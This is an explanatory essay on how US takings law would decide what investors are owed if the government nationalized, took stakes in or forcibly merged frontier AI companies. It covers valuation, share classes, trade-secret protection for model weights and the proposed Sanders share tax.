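# Compensating investors when frontier AI companies are nationalized or forcibly merged

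## What investors own and what a takeover would take from them

Nationalization transfers a company's ownership or control to the state. In a forced merger, the state orders companies to combine, whether or not it becomes an owner. Governments have nationalized railways, coal mines and banks, and each time they had to settle what the former owners would get. They would face the same problem with frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Investors' claims on these businesses are worth several trillion dollars.

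In the United States, eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use even when the owner refuses to sell. A taking is a use of that power, or some other government act with much the same effect on the owner. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for a taking. This is normally the property's fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is forced to deal. A president would probably need authority from Congress both to take companies of this size and to pay the compensation.

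Compensating investors became a practical question in 2026 for two reasons. SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, so a takeover would now affect ordinary shareholders as well as founders, staff and venture funds. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and the federal government's purchases of stakes in private companies also made public ownership a common topic of political debate.

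### Shares, options and convertible notes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually gives its holder a claim on part of whatever the company pays out after paying its lenders, and a vote in choosing the directors. A company can separate these two rights by issuing more than one class of share.

Anthropic separates votes from financial claims more elaborately than most. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document filed before a company sells shares to the public, the Class A shares available to the public carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on the company's money but no vote, except where the law requires one. Their holders are mainly strategic investors, meaning shareholders that are also suppliers, customers or rivals. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a government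 that bought them would probably gain votes the seller never had. Classes T and F give their holders control without any claim on the money. Employees have another class, with votes on only a few matters.

Investors and staff also hold rights that may become shares later. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If an employee holds 100 options at $20 and the shares trade at $83, using the options costs $2,000 and yields shares worth $8,300, a gain of $6,300. Accountants often convert this gain into a number of shares by the treasury stock method. The $2,000 would buy back about 24 shares at the market price, so the 100 options count as about 76 new shares. If the price rises to $112, the same options count as about 82, so the number of shares to pay for depends slightly on the price per share.

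A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares at a set price. The note is worth roughly the sum lent when the shares are worth little, because the lender prefers repayment, and as much as the shares when their price is high. Amazon's notes in Anthropic are an extreme case. Their principal is $6.2 billion, but *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the final prospectus, valued the shares they convert into at about $152.8 billion at the offering price. A government that treated such notes as ordinary debt would therefore calculate far less compensation than one that treated them as shares.

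The notes also distort the company's accounts. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the nine months to September 30, 2026, and Oreskovic (2026) explained in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that most of the loss came from how the company accounts for its convertible notes. It carries them as a debt at their current value, so when the business becomes more valuable, the debt grows and the company books a loss. The loss therefore mostly reflects a rise in the company's value and doesn't show that the shares are worthless.

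A company's fully diluted value is its share price multiplied by its outstanding (existing) shares plus all the shares that options, notes and similar rights could create. The narrower measure counts only the outstanding shares.

### What the companies are worth

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Most news reports said this valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) correctly described as a fully diluted figure. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May.

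Other reports gave much lower totals, almost entirely because they counted shares differently. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering, worth about $1.10 trillion at $83 each. Including every additional share that the company's plans and contracts could create raises the count to 18.14 billion and the value to $1.51 trillion. The roughly $400 billion difference comes from options, stock that employees have yet to earn, the part of Amazon's notes that did not convert at the offering, and smaller items such as shares due under a donation match. Before the company had set a price, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in one morning's headlines, all consistent with the same filing.

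Reports still disagreed about the company's value once trading began. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) and $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) reported that the price had reached $112.71 by the morning of December 2. The last row of the table multiplies that price by the two share counts, including the extra shares the underwriters bought.

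| Anthropic's share price | Value, outstanding shares only | Value, fully diluted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83.00 (offering, November 18) | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close, November 19) | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $112.71 (morning of December 2) | about $1.5 trillion | about $2.1 trillion |

The "$1.5 trillion" figure was the wide count in November, but two weeks later the same figure was the narrow count. The wide count is the better guide for a takeover of the whole company because it includes options and notes, which are also property that their holders would expect to be paid for.

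Even the narrow count includes about 847 million shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, that Anthropic placed in a Public Benefit Fund held by its own subsidiary. A government that bought the entire company and paid for those shares would be paying a body it had just acquired.

A market price is also the price of a small stake. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, about 8 percent of those outstanding, and the buyers gained no control over the company (Anthropic 2026). A buyer who wants control usually pays a control premium, an extra amount on top of the market price. The buyers in the offering were paying mostly for expected future profits, since Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, which is small compared with its $1.5 trillion valuation.

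OpenAI is still a private company, so its valuation comes from negotiated funding rounds. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the $1.25 trillion figure in early November, and the round was still open a month later. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it had expected. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* put the money raised so far at about $11 billion. That is less than 1 percent of the company at the stated valuation, so $1.25 trillion is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than a share price set by thousands of people trading every day.

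AI businesses inside larger firms have no market price of their own. Elon Musk's xAI belongs to SpaceX, which acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and stood at about $1.95 trillion on November 19, as ABC News reported, but that figure covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and investors can own a piece of it only by buying Alphabet shares, which also cover businesses such as search advertising. A government that wanted only DeepMind would have to estimate its value from internal information.

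### A running example

The following sections use one invented case. Company A is worth $1.5 trillion and company B $1 trillion, both fully diluted. Division C, part of a larger firm, is worth $0.5 trillion, bringing the total to $3 trillion. The sizes are loosely realistic, but none of the three represents a real business. The value of C in particular is an assumption that a real valuer would have to defend.

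### Five forms of takeover

The simplest form of takeover is for the state to buy all the shares. It pays every holder and becomes the sole owner, while the company keeps its staff, contracts and debts. For A and B together this costs $2.5 trillion before any control premium. If A's ownership had the same mix as Anthropic's at the offering, about $1.1 trillion of its $1.5 trillion would go to the owners of existing shares and about $0.4 trillion to holders of options, notes and other rights. C has no outside shareholders, so the state would buy it from the parent firm. The parent's investors would keep their shares, and the parent would hold $0.5 trillion in cash or government bonds in place of its AI division.

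Buying a majority is cheaper, since the state needs only a little over half the votes. But in a company with Anthropic's mix of shares, options and notes, a state that bought 51 percent of the outstanding shares would hold only about 37 percent once everyone else's options and notes had become shares. To keep its majority, it would have to buy more than half of the fully diluted total, which would cost about $0.75 trillion for A. It would also have to make sure that its shares carried votes and that no special class could outvote them. The remaining investors would keep their shares as minority owners, but those shares might be worth less under a controlling shareholder that may care more about safety or national defense than about profit.

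If a company separates control and the claim on profits into different share classes, the state could take only the controlling shares. Ordinary investors in A would keep their entire claim on its profits, worth $1.5 trillion the day before the takeover, but would lose the people they had trusted to run it. The controlling shares would be hard to price because, with no claim on profits, they produce no income on which to base a valuation. This could be the cheapest of the five forms of takeover on paper. Any loss would fall mostly on the ordinary investors, whose shares the state had not taken, and whether the state would owe them compensation is a separate legal question.

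The state could also take the company's assets instead of its shares: the trained models, the code, the chips and the data center leases. The payment then goes to the company, and shareholders receive money only if the company distributes it, after lenders' claims are met. They still own the company, which would have a lot of cash but perhaps no product. This method suits a division such as C, which may not be a separate legal entity, and it lets the state leave behind the parts it does not want. However, a working business is usually worth more than its separate assets, and valuers include this surplus in going-concern value. In an AI company, much of the surplus comes from researchers who know how to build the next model, and the state cannot seize them. If the state pays only for the separate assets, the owners lose the surplus and the state may not gain it.

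Finally, the state could order A, B and C to merge. It might pay nothing, and the owners would instead exchange their old holdings for shares in the merged entity. If the shares followed the values in the example, A's investors would get half of the merged entity, B's a third, and C's parent firm a sixth. Investors can lose money in a forced merger from the exchange ratio alone. If B's investors received 40 percent of an entity worth $3 trillion, they would hold $1.2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and the extra $0.2 trillion would come from the other owners' shares. The merger would also change what everyone owns. Someone who bought A because they expected it to beat B would now own part of both, under managers that neither set of owners may have chosen. A government could also combine the forms, such as by ordering the merger first and buying a majority of the merged entity later.

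## Whether payment is owed

If the government took over company A without paying, A's investors would sue under the Takings Clause. A court would have to decide whether they had lost property, whether the government had taken it, and whether it had done so for a public use. Investors who win on the first two points can claim money. Without a public use, the government may not take the property at all, even if it pays full price.

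### What counts as property

Shares clearly count as property under the Takings Clause. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin argued that stock is private property, so Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock of major AI companies would be a taking, just as taking half of a house would be. Somin also opposes the plan on political grounds, but this part of his argument follows established law. The clause also covers options and convertible notes, which are contract rights.

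Chips, servers and buildings are property too, although AI companies rent much of their computing power. If the government seizes a data center that an AI company rents, it would have to pay the landlord for the building and the company for whatever the lease was worth.

The Takings Clause also protects trade secrets that state law treats as property, although this is less obvious because they are intangible. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such secrets are protected in the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides, and the agency could then use the data to assess competitors' applications.

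Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on when the company submitted them. From October 1972 to September 1978 the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality, so using or publishing data submitted in those years in breach of the guarantee was a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted earlier, when there was no such guarantee, or later, when applicants knew in advance how the agency might use their data. Justice O'Connor disagreed in part and would also have treated publication of the pre-1972 data as a taking.

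Courts have not settled whether the Takings Clause covers patents. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points to two decisions that went against patent owners. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that they could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents, and in 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel. But the Supreme Court also wrote that year that it was not deciding the Takings Clause question. The dispute has limited practical importance because a federal statute already lets patent owners sue for compensation when the government uses their inventions without a license.

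Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how an AI model responds. They are probably an AI company's most valuable asset, but most intellectual property law fits them badly. As Musser explains, copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents protect only inventions specific enough to define in an application, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. That leaves trade secret law as the main protection. Closely guarded weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, so a court would probably treat them as property under *Monsanto*. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up this protection.

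The government cannot take a company's staff along with the company, because staff are not property. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and courts do not order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave. California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, also voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher at A could therefore quit on the day of the takeover and start work for a rival. Departing staff may not take the company's secrets, but they can use their general skill and experience elsewhere. The government might therefore lose researchers after paying a price that assumed they would stay.

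### How courts decide whether the government took it

When the government seizes property outright, courts find a taking even if the loss is small and the reason is good. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a price-support program that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government in some years without payment. The share was 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes, holding that the government must pay for movable property it seizes, just as it must pay for land. The growers had kept a right to any profit left after the government sold the raisins, but the Court held that this did not change the result. By the same logic, a government that seized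 A's shares and left investors a claim on future profits would still have taken the shares.

A regulation can also be a taking, even though the owner keeps the property. South Carolina barred David Lucas from building on two beachfront lots that had cost him $975,000. In 1992 the Supreme Court held in his case that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking. It added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. This rule may therefore protect only land, in which case it would be of little use to AI investors.

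Most regulations leave property with some value, and courts then use a looser test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had made Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- how much value the owner lost;
- how far the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested;
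- the character of the government's act.

Musser calls the last factor "often mysterious", but it generally favors owners when the act resembles eminent domain and favors the government when the act is a general rule that affects many people. Penn Central lost, largely because it could keep running the station and earn a reasonable return. Courts have no formula for combining the factors, and owners rarely win.

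### Trade secrets in court

Courts have decided few cases about the taking of trade secrets, and they disagree on which test to use. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them in the interest of public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the requirement as an uncompensated taking. Musser notes that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One reasoned that publishing a secret destroys it completely, so the total-loss rule applied. The other thought that rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

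The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been less generous to owners. Oregon requires drug companies to file reports explaining certain price increases, and it may publish trade secrets from those reports if it finds that the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court rejected the industry's takings claim. According to Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, the court declined to apply the total-loss rule because trade secrets are not land and because it was unclear that publication would make them useless. It then applied *Penn Central* and concluded that companies in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay confidential.

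This reasoning could hurt AI companies as AI regulation grows. xAI urged the Supreme Court to review the decision in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). It pointed out that pesticide makers had also worked under heavy regulation for decades, yet Monsanto won on part of its data. It also argued that a trade secret's value comes from its secrecy, so forced publication amounts to seizing it. The first argument is stronger. The Court in *Monsanto* relied on a specific statutory guarantee of secrecy, which heavy regulation alone does not cancel. But the Court denied compensation where there was no guarantee, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that every forced publication is a taking. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing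 Law*.

xAI has also brought a case of its own. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering matters such as its sources, its size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without payment. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI's position was also awkward because, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law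 (AB2013)*, observed, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed, and on November 18 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Even a clear loss for xAI would reveal little about a takeover. A summary of training data gives away much less than a copy of the weights, and a company whose weights the government had copied could easily identify the secret it had lost. Investors seeking large sums from the federal government would also sue in a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims, which neither the First nor the Ninth Circuit binds.

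### Seizing shares

Seizing A's shares is an outright appropriation, so a court would not need to consider how much value the investors had left or what they had expected. If the government took half of A, it would owe about $0.75 trillion. Somin argues that the government could not avoid paying by calling the seizure a tax, although the exact boundary between a tax and a taking is sometimes unclear.

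The government can also take a business without taking title to its shares. In 1943 it seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and ran them for several months, largely through their existing managers. The Pewee Coal Company sued, and the Supreme Court later held that the seizure was a taking and that the government had to cover some of the company's operating losses.

Suppose instead that the government took only the controlling shares in A. It would owe their holders the value of those shares. Ordinary investors would have a much weaker claim, because the government would have taken nothing that belonged to them. Courts usually deny compensation for losses that follow indirectly from the taking of someone else's property. The investors could argue under *Penn Central* that new managers had ruined the value of their shares, but they would probably need to show an extreme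 loss. Their position would improve if the government used its control to make A provide models or services for free, since A itself would then have lost property.

### Copying the weights

Copying is harder to classify because the company keeps its own copy. Suppose federal officials copied A's weights onto government computers, kept them secret and used them for defense work. A could still sell access to its models, so its loss would not be total. Its best argument would be that the government had acquired something valuable for its own use, as it did with the Hornes' raisins. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court described the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret and treated unauthorized use as an invasion of that right, even though Monsanto still had its data.

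More recent land cases have made the right to exclude even more important. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for limited periods. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has warned that reading such language broadly would make any interference with an owner's right to exclude an automatic taking and threaten ordinary economic regulation. A court that shared this concern would probably apply the *Penn Central* test to model weights. A company could still have a strong claim under that test, because copying its main asset for government use looks a lot like eminent domain.

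The result would then depend mainly on what the government had told A beforehand. If A had shared the weights with a federal agency under a promise of confidentiality, its claim would be strong. If a statute had required developers to deposit their weights and made clear from the start that the government might use them, the claim would be much weaker for models trained after the statute took effect. Sokhansanj similarly argues that AB 2013 is more open to challenge because it also covers models released before the law existed.

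Publishing the weights or giving them to a competitor would do more damage, and A would have a better chance of being paid. But the government could argue that the loss was partial, since A would still have its customers, chips and plans for the next model. Whether the loss counts as total depends on whether the court looks at the weights alone or at the whole business. In land cases, courts usually consider the whole parcel.

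The government could also train its own model to imitate A's, using only the answers A's model gives to ordinary users. Musser describes this technique, called distillation, as a reason AI companies closely guard information about their models. Trade secret law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, so the government would probably not have taken anything, though it might have broken A's terms of service.

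### Ordering a merger

Forcing healthy companies to combine has little direct precedent. The nearest is the federal reorganization of bankrupt railroads in the 1970s. A forced merger resembles a seizure, because investors lose the shares they chose to buy and receive different ones. It also resembles an ordinary merger, in which a majority of shareholders can bind a minority that objects.

A court would probably focus on the exchange ratio. If the owners received shares in the merged entity in proportion to their companies' values, A's investors would have little left to claim, because the new shares would already have compensated them. But if B's investors received 40 percent instead of a third, the other owners would lose $0.2 trillion. If they shared that loss in proportion to their contributions, A's investors would lose $0.15 trillion and C's parent firm would lose $0.05 trillion. They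 could claim those amounts from the government, even though the value had gone to B's investors, because the government had ordered the exchange.

The government might instead argue that the merger order merely regulates the companies and that *Penn Central* applies. It would then be more likely to avoid paying, since a 10 percent loss is small under that test. This argument is more plausible if A survives as a separate company that must pool its research with the others than if the order cancels A's shares.

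### Forbidding further training

A ban on training new models would probably cost investors a great deal and give them no right to payment. The government would acquire nothing, so the rule in *Horne* would not apply. The companies could continue to sell their existing models, so the loss would not be total. Courts would therefore apply *Penn Central*, under which they have tolerated very large losses. The opinion cited earlier cases in which land had lost 75 and 87.5 percent of its value without compensation. A training ban that reduced A's value from $1.5 trillion to $0.3 trillion would cause a loss of 80 percent.

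During the Second World War the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the mine owners were owed nothing because the government had never taken possession of the mines or used them. The AI companies could reply that investors paid mostly for future models, so a ban would destroy the main thing they bought. This would help them on the first two *Penn Central* factors. But courts are least willing to find a taking when the government imposes a general safety rule, and investors have had years of warning that governments might restrict advanced AI. Investors would have a better case if the ban applied to only one company.

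### Public use

The public-use requirement is unlikely to stop a takeover. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), a Connecticut city took private homes as part of a plan to attract business and create more than 1,000 jobs. Much of the land would go to private developers. The Supreme Court upheld the plan five to four, holding that public use covers any public purpose, including economic development. Many states then passed laws against such takings, but those laws do not bind the federal government.

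Congress could justify taking over AI companies on grounds of national security or public safety, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess it. The public-use requirement matters most for a forced merger, which can transfer property from one group of private investors to another. *Kelo* still forbids a taking whose real purpose is to benefit a particular private party. If one company's investors could show that officials had designed the merger to enrich the other company's owners, a court could block it. However, the Court in *Monsanto* accepted a law that helped a company's competitors, because Congress had a public reason to make it easier for new firms to enter the market. A reasonable safety argument for the merger would probably satisfy the requirement.

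### Money or an order to stop

Investors who prove a taking usually get money, and the takeover goes ahead. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that courts should not block a taking that the law authorizes if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Tucker Act normally allows such suits against the federal government. The government does not have to pay in advance, so A's former investors could spend years arguing about the price while the government ran the company.

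A court is more likely to strike down a law that gives owners no way to claim compensation. Musser attributes the result in *Philip Morris* to this problem, since Massachusetts had given tobacco companies no such procedure. By contrast, the pesticide statute in *Monsanto* sent some disputes to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court allowed this. Musser therefore advises legislators to include a compensation procedure in laws that may reveal trade secrets, and the same advice applies to a takeover. If Congress took A's shares and expressly refused to pay, judges might conclude that it had also ruled out claims under the Tucker Act, and they could then block the seizure.

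Courts will also stop a takeover ordered without legal authority. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure, and the mills went back to their owners. Courts could likewise block a president who seized an AI company without clear authority from Congress, even if the government offered full payment.

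The table assumes that Congress has authorized each act and that the act serves a public use. The confidence levels are rough judgments, because no court has ruled on any of these acts taken against an AI company.

| Act | Likely result | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizing all or some of the shares | Government owes payment | Very high |
| Seizing chips or buildings | Government owes payment to whoever owns or leases them | Very high |
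| Seizing only the controlling shares | Government owes their holders, but probably not ordinary investors | High for the holders, moderate for ordinary investors |
| Copying weights for secret government use | Government probably owes payment, unless the company had clear warning | Moderate |
| Publishing weights or giving them to a competitor | Government probably owes payment, unless the company had clear warning | Moderate to high |
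| Ordering a merger at a fair exchange ratio | Government owes little or nothing | Moderate |
| Ordering a merger at an unfair exchange ratio | Government owes the shortfall | Moderate |
| Forbidding all companies to train new models | Government owes nothing | Moderate to high |
| Forbidding one company to train new models | Government probably owes nothing | Low to moderate |

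## Ways to gain ownership or control without full payment

A government that seized the shares of A, B and C would owe about $3 trillion, so it would have good reason to seek a cheaper option. It could make the companies pay a tax in shares, press them to give it a stake, put them under a supervisor, order their owners to sell, or ban part of what they do. The federal government has tried most of these in other industries, and one senator has proposed the share tax for AI. Courts have let the government pay little or nothing in several such cases, but usually because the company was failing, had agreed to the terms, or had long operated under laws that gave its investors reason to expect such action.

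### The Sanders bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies give the federal government half of their stock. The bill calls this an excise tax, a tax on a particular activity or product. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this definition includes firms such as Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

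Firms with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the tax would apply only to that part. The bill forbids such firms from owning an AI company, so C's parent would have to sell C or distribute C's shares to its own investors. The government would receive half of C.

Companies would pay in newly issued shares. Suppose company A has 11 billion shares outstanding, and options and notes could create another 4 billion. A would issue 11 billion new shares to the government, which would then own half of the 22 billion outstanding. Whenever A later issued a share to an employee or noteholder, it would have to issue another to the government, so that options and notes could not dilute the government's stake below half.

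A's investors would keep all their shares, but their combined claim would fall from $1.5 trillion to $0.75 trillion. The total loss across A, B and C would be $1.5 trillion. Employees with options would lose proportionally more. For the employee with 100 options at an exercise price of $20, halving an $83 share price would cut the gain by about two-thirds, from $6,300 to $2,150, unless the company lowered the exercise price.

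A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The government would receive the same mix of share classes each company already had, including half of any class that carries control. The commission would elect as many directors as it could to each company's board, and those directors could favor workers, public safety or the environment even at the other owners' expense. Private investors' remaining half might therefore be worth less than $0.75 trillion.

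Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* put the fund's initial value at about $7 trillion. The bill allows annual spending of 5 percent of the fund, or $350 billion, enough to pay everyone in the country about $1,000. The source of the cash is unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expected to rely on dividends. The bill's wording is slightly looser, since it forbids only payouts that require a sale. But AI companies rarely pay dividends, as the tax scholar Avi-Yonah observed in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). The government would have to sell shares or use its votes to force the companies to pay out money they might otherwise spend on research.

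If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders or another member could reintroduce it.

### Whether the share tax is a taking

The government owes no compensation for an ordinary tax. Responding in Reason to a newspaper article in which Sanders previewed the plan, Ilya Somin warned that if calling something a tax were enough to avoid compensation, the government could take over a house by demanding an "in-kind tax" payable in the right to use the land. Somin also stressed that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and control is a large part of ownership.

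Sanders based the bill on a proposal in *Sharing the Algorithm* by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who defend it as a use of Congress's broad power to tax. They argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones and confiscates nothing. This distinction is real but small, because A's investors would lose exactly as much money as if the government had seized half of their shares, and A would have to give away shares it could otherwise sell.

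Bearer-Friend and Polcz's better argument, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, is that governments have long collected taxes in goods. Maryland once required oyster packers to hand over 10 percent of their empty shells, or the cash value if the state preferred, and used the shells to restore its oyster beds. In *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare shares to the shells, which the Court called "ordinary articles of commerce".

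The Supreme Court narrowed that precedent in *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case, after the government cited the oyster shells in its defense. The Court replied that the wild oysters had belonged to Maryland, so the packers were paying for state property, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. Sanders's bill opens with a finding that AI is "a public resource" built on humanity's collective knowledge. That might make AI more like the oysters than the raisins, but no law gives the public title to A's models. Somin adds that almost everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, so the same reasoning would justify taking almost anything.

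Courts may also treat a demand for money differently from a seizure of specific property, as *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) showed. Congress had ordered coal companies to fund health care for retired miners, and it charged Eastern tens of millions of dollars even though Eastern had left mining in the 1960s. Five justices struck down the charge against Eastern. Four called it a taking because it was heavy, retroactive and out of proportion to anything Eastern had promised. The fifth, Justice Kennedy, thought it was unfair enough to violate due process, the guarantee against arbitrary government action. But he and the four dissenters said it was not a taking, because a duty to pay money does not take any specific piece of property.

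Unlike a demand for money, a demand for shares singles out specific property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this the biggest hurdle for their tax. They respond that investors treat listed shares as nearly equivalent to cash, though they acknowledge that no court has tested this argument. The argument is stronger for a listed company than for a private one such as OpenAI. It also fits badly with the purpose of the bill, since Sanders wants the shares partly for their votes, which cash does not carry.

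*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* concerned the opposite situation, a demand for money that looked like a taking. A local agency refused Coy Koontz a permit to build on Florida wetlands unless he shrank the project or paid to improve public land elsewhere. Because the agency had tied the payment to a particular piece of land, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2013 that the demand must be closely connected to the harm the building would cause and roughly proportional to it. The Court also repeated that taxes are not takings and thought judges could usually tell the two apart, which the dissenters doubted. Michael Dorf, in *Distinguishing Taxes from Takings* (Dorf on Law, 2013), thought the Court might eventually distinguish charges that officials set case by case from charges that apply generally. In 2024 the Court rejected part of that idea, holding that permit conditions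 written into legislation can also be takings, but it left open how strictly to review a standard fee that applies to a whole class of owners.

The breadth of Sanders's bill helps it in court, though critics such as Axios consider it a practical flaw. It also helps that the tax follows a general formula and that the proceeds would go to the public at large. But the bill takes specific property, offers no option to pay in cash, and claims half of each company and half of the votes. A court would probably call this a taking, though less confidently than if the government had seized existing shares. Even Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote that they did not envision a controlling stake. A tax of, say, 5 percent, payable in cash or shares, would be much safer legally.

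Opponents would also argue that this is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Such a division would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies concentrated in one state. The bill describes its levy as an excise on AI activity, but the amount depends on how much stock a company has, not how much AI it sells. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on American shareholders' portions of a foreign company's undistributed income but explicitly left open whether Congress could tax holdings or wealth.

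The companies would probably have to hand over the shares first and sue afterwards, because a federal statute generally stops courts from blocking tax collection. By then, government appointees might hold half the seats on the board that decides whether to sue.

### Stakes that companies agree to give

A company that hands over shares by agreement has a much weaker claim to compensation, because the government can say it took nothing by force. Somin considers stakes obtained through subsidies or regulatory threats legally doubtful, but "less obviously unconstitutional" than the Sanders plan. Such stakes have become common. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the federal government had bought into 40 companies by November 2026.

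Intel, the chipmaker, was the model for many of these deals. In August 2025 President Trump publicly called for its chief executive to resign. Later that month the company agreed to sell the government 433 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion. Much of that money was grants the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid. The price was $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so the government received stock worth about $1.9 billion more than it paid.

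Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) argued that the government's purchase of Intel shares was a taking, because the government paid with money it already owed and pressed Intel to accept a discount. The objection to the discount is strong if Intel had no real choice, but Intel's board signed the agreement, and the government dropped some conditions on the grants in return. To undo the deal, Intel would have to prove duress, which generally requires an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. A threat to do something lawful usually does not count.

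Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (July 2, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. The government had considerable leverage at the time. OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of a model at the administration's request, and Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because the government had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals.

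The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early, and no transfer of shares appears to have followed. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) wrote in late August, in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, that Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were still offering their own versions of a public fund. Polcz and Bearer-Friend expect any voluntary deal to involve nonvoting shares or a contractual portion of revenue, which a later administration could cancel.

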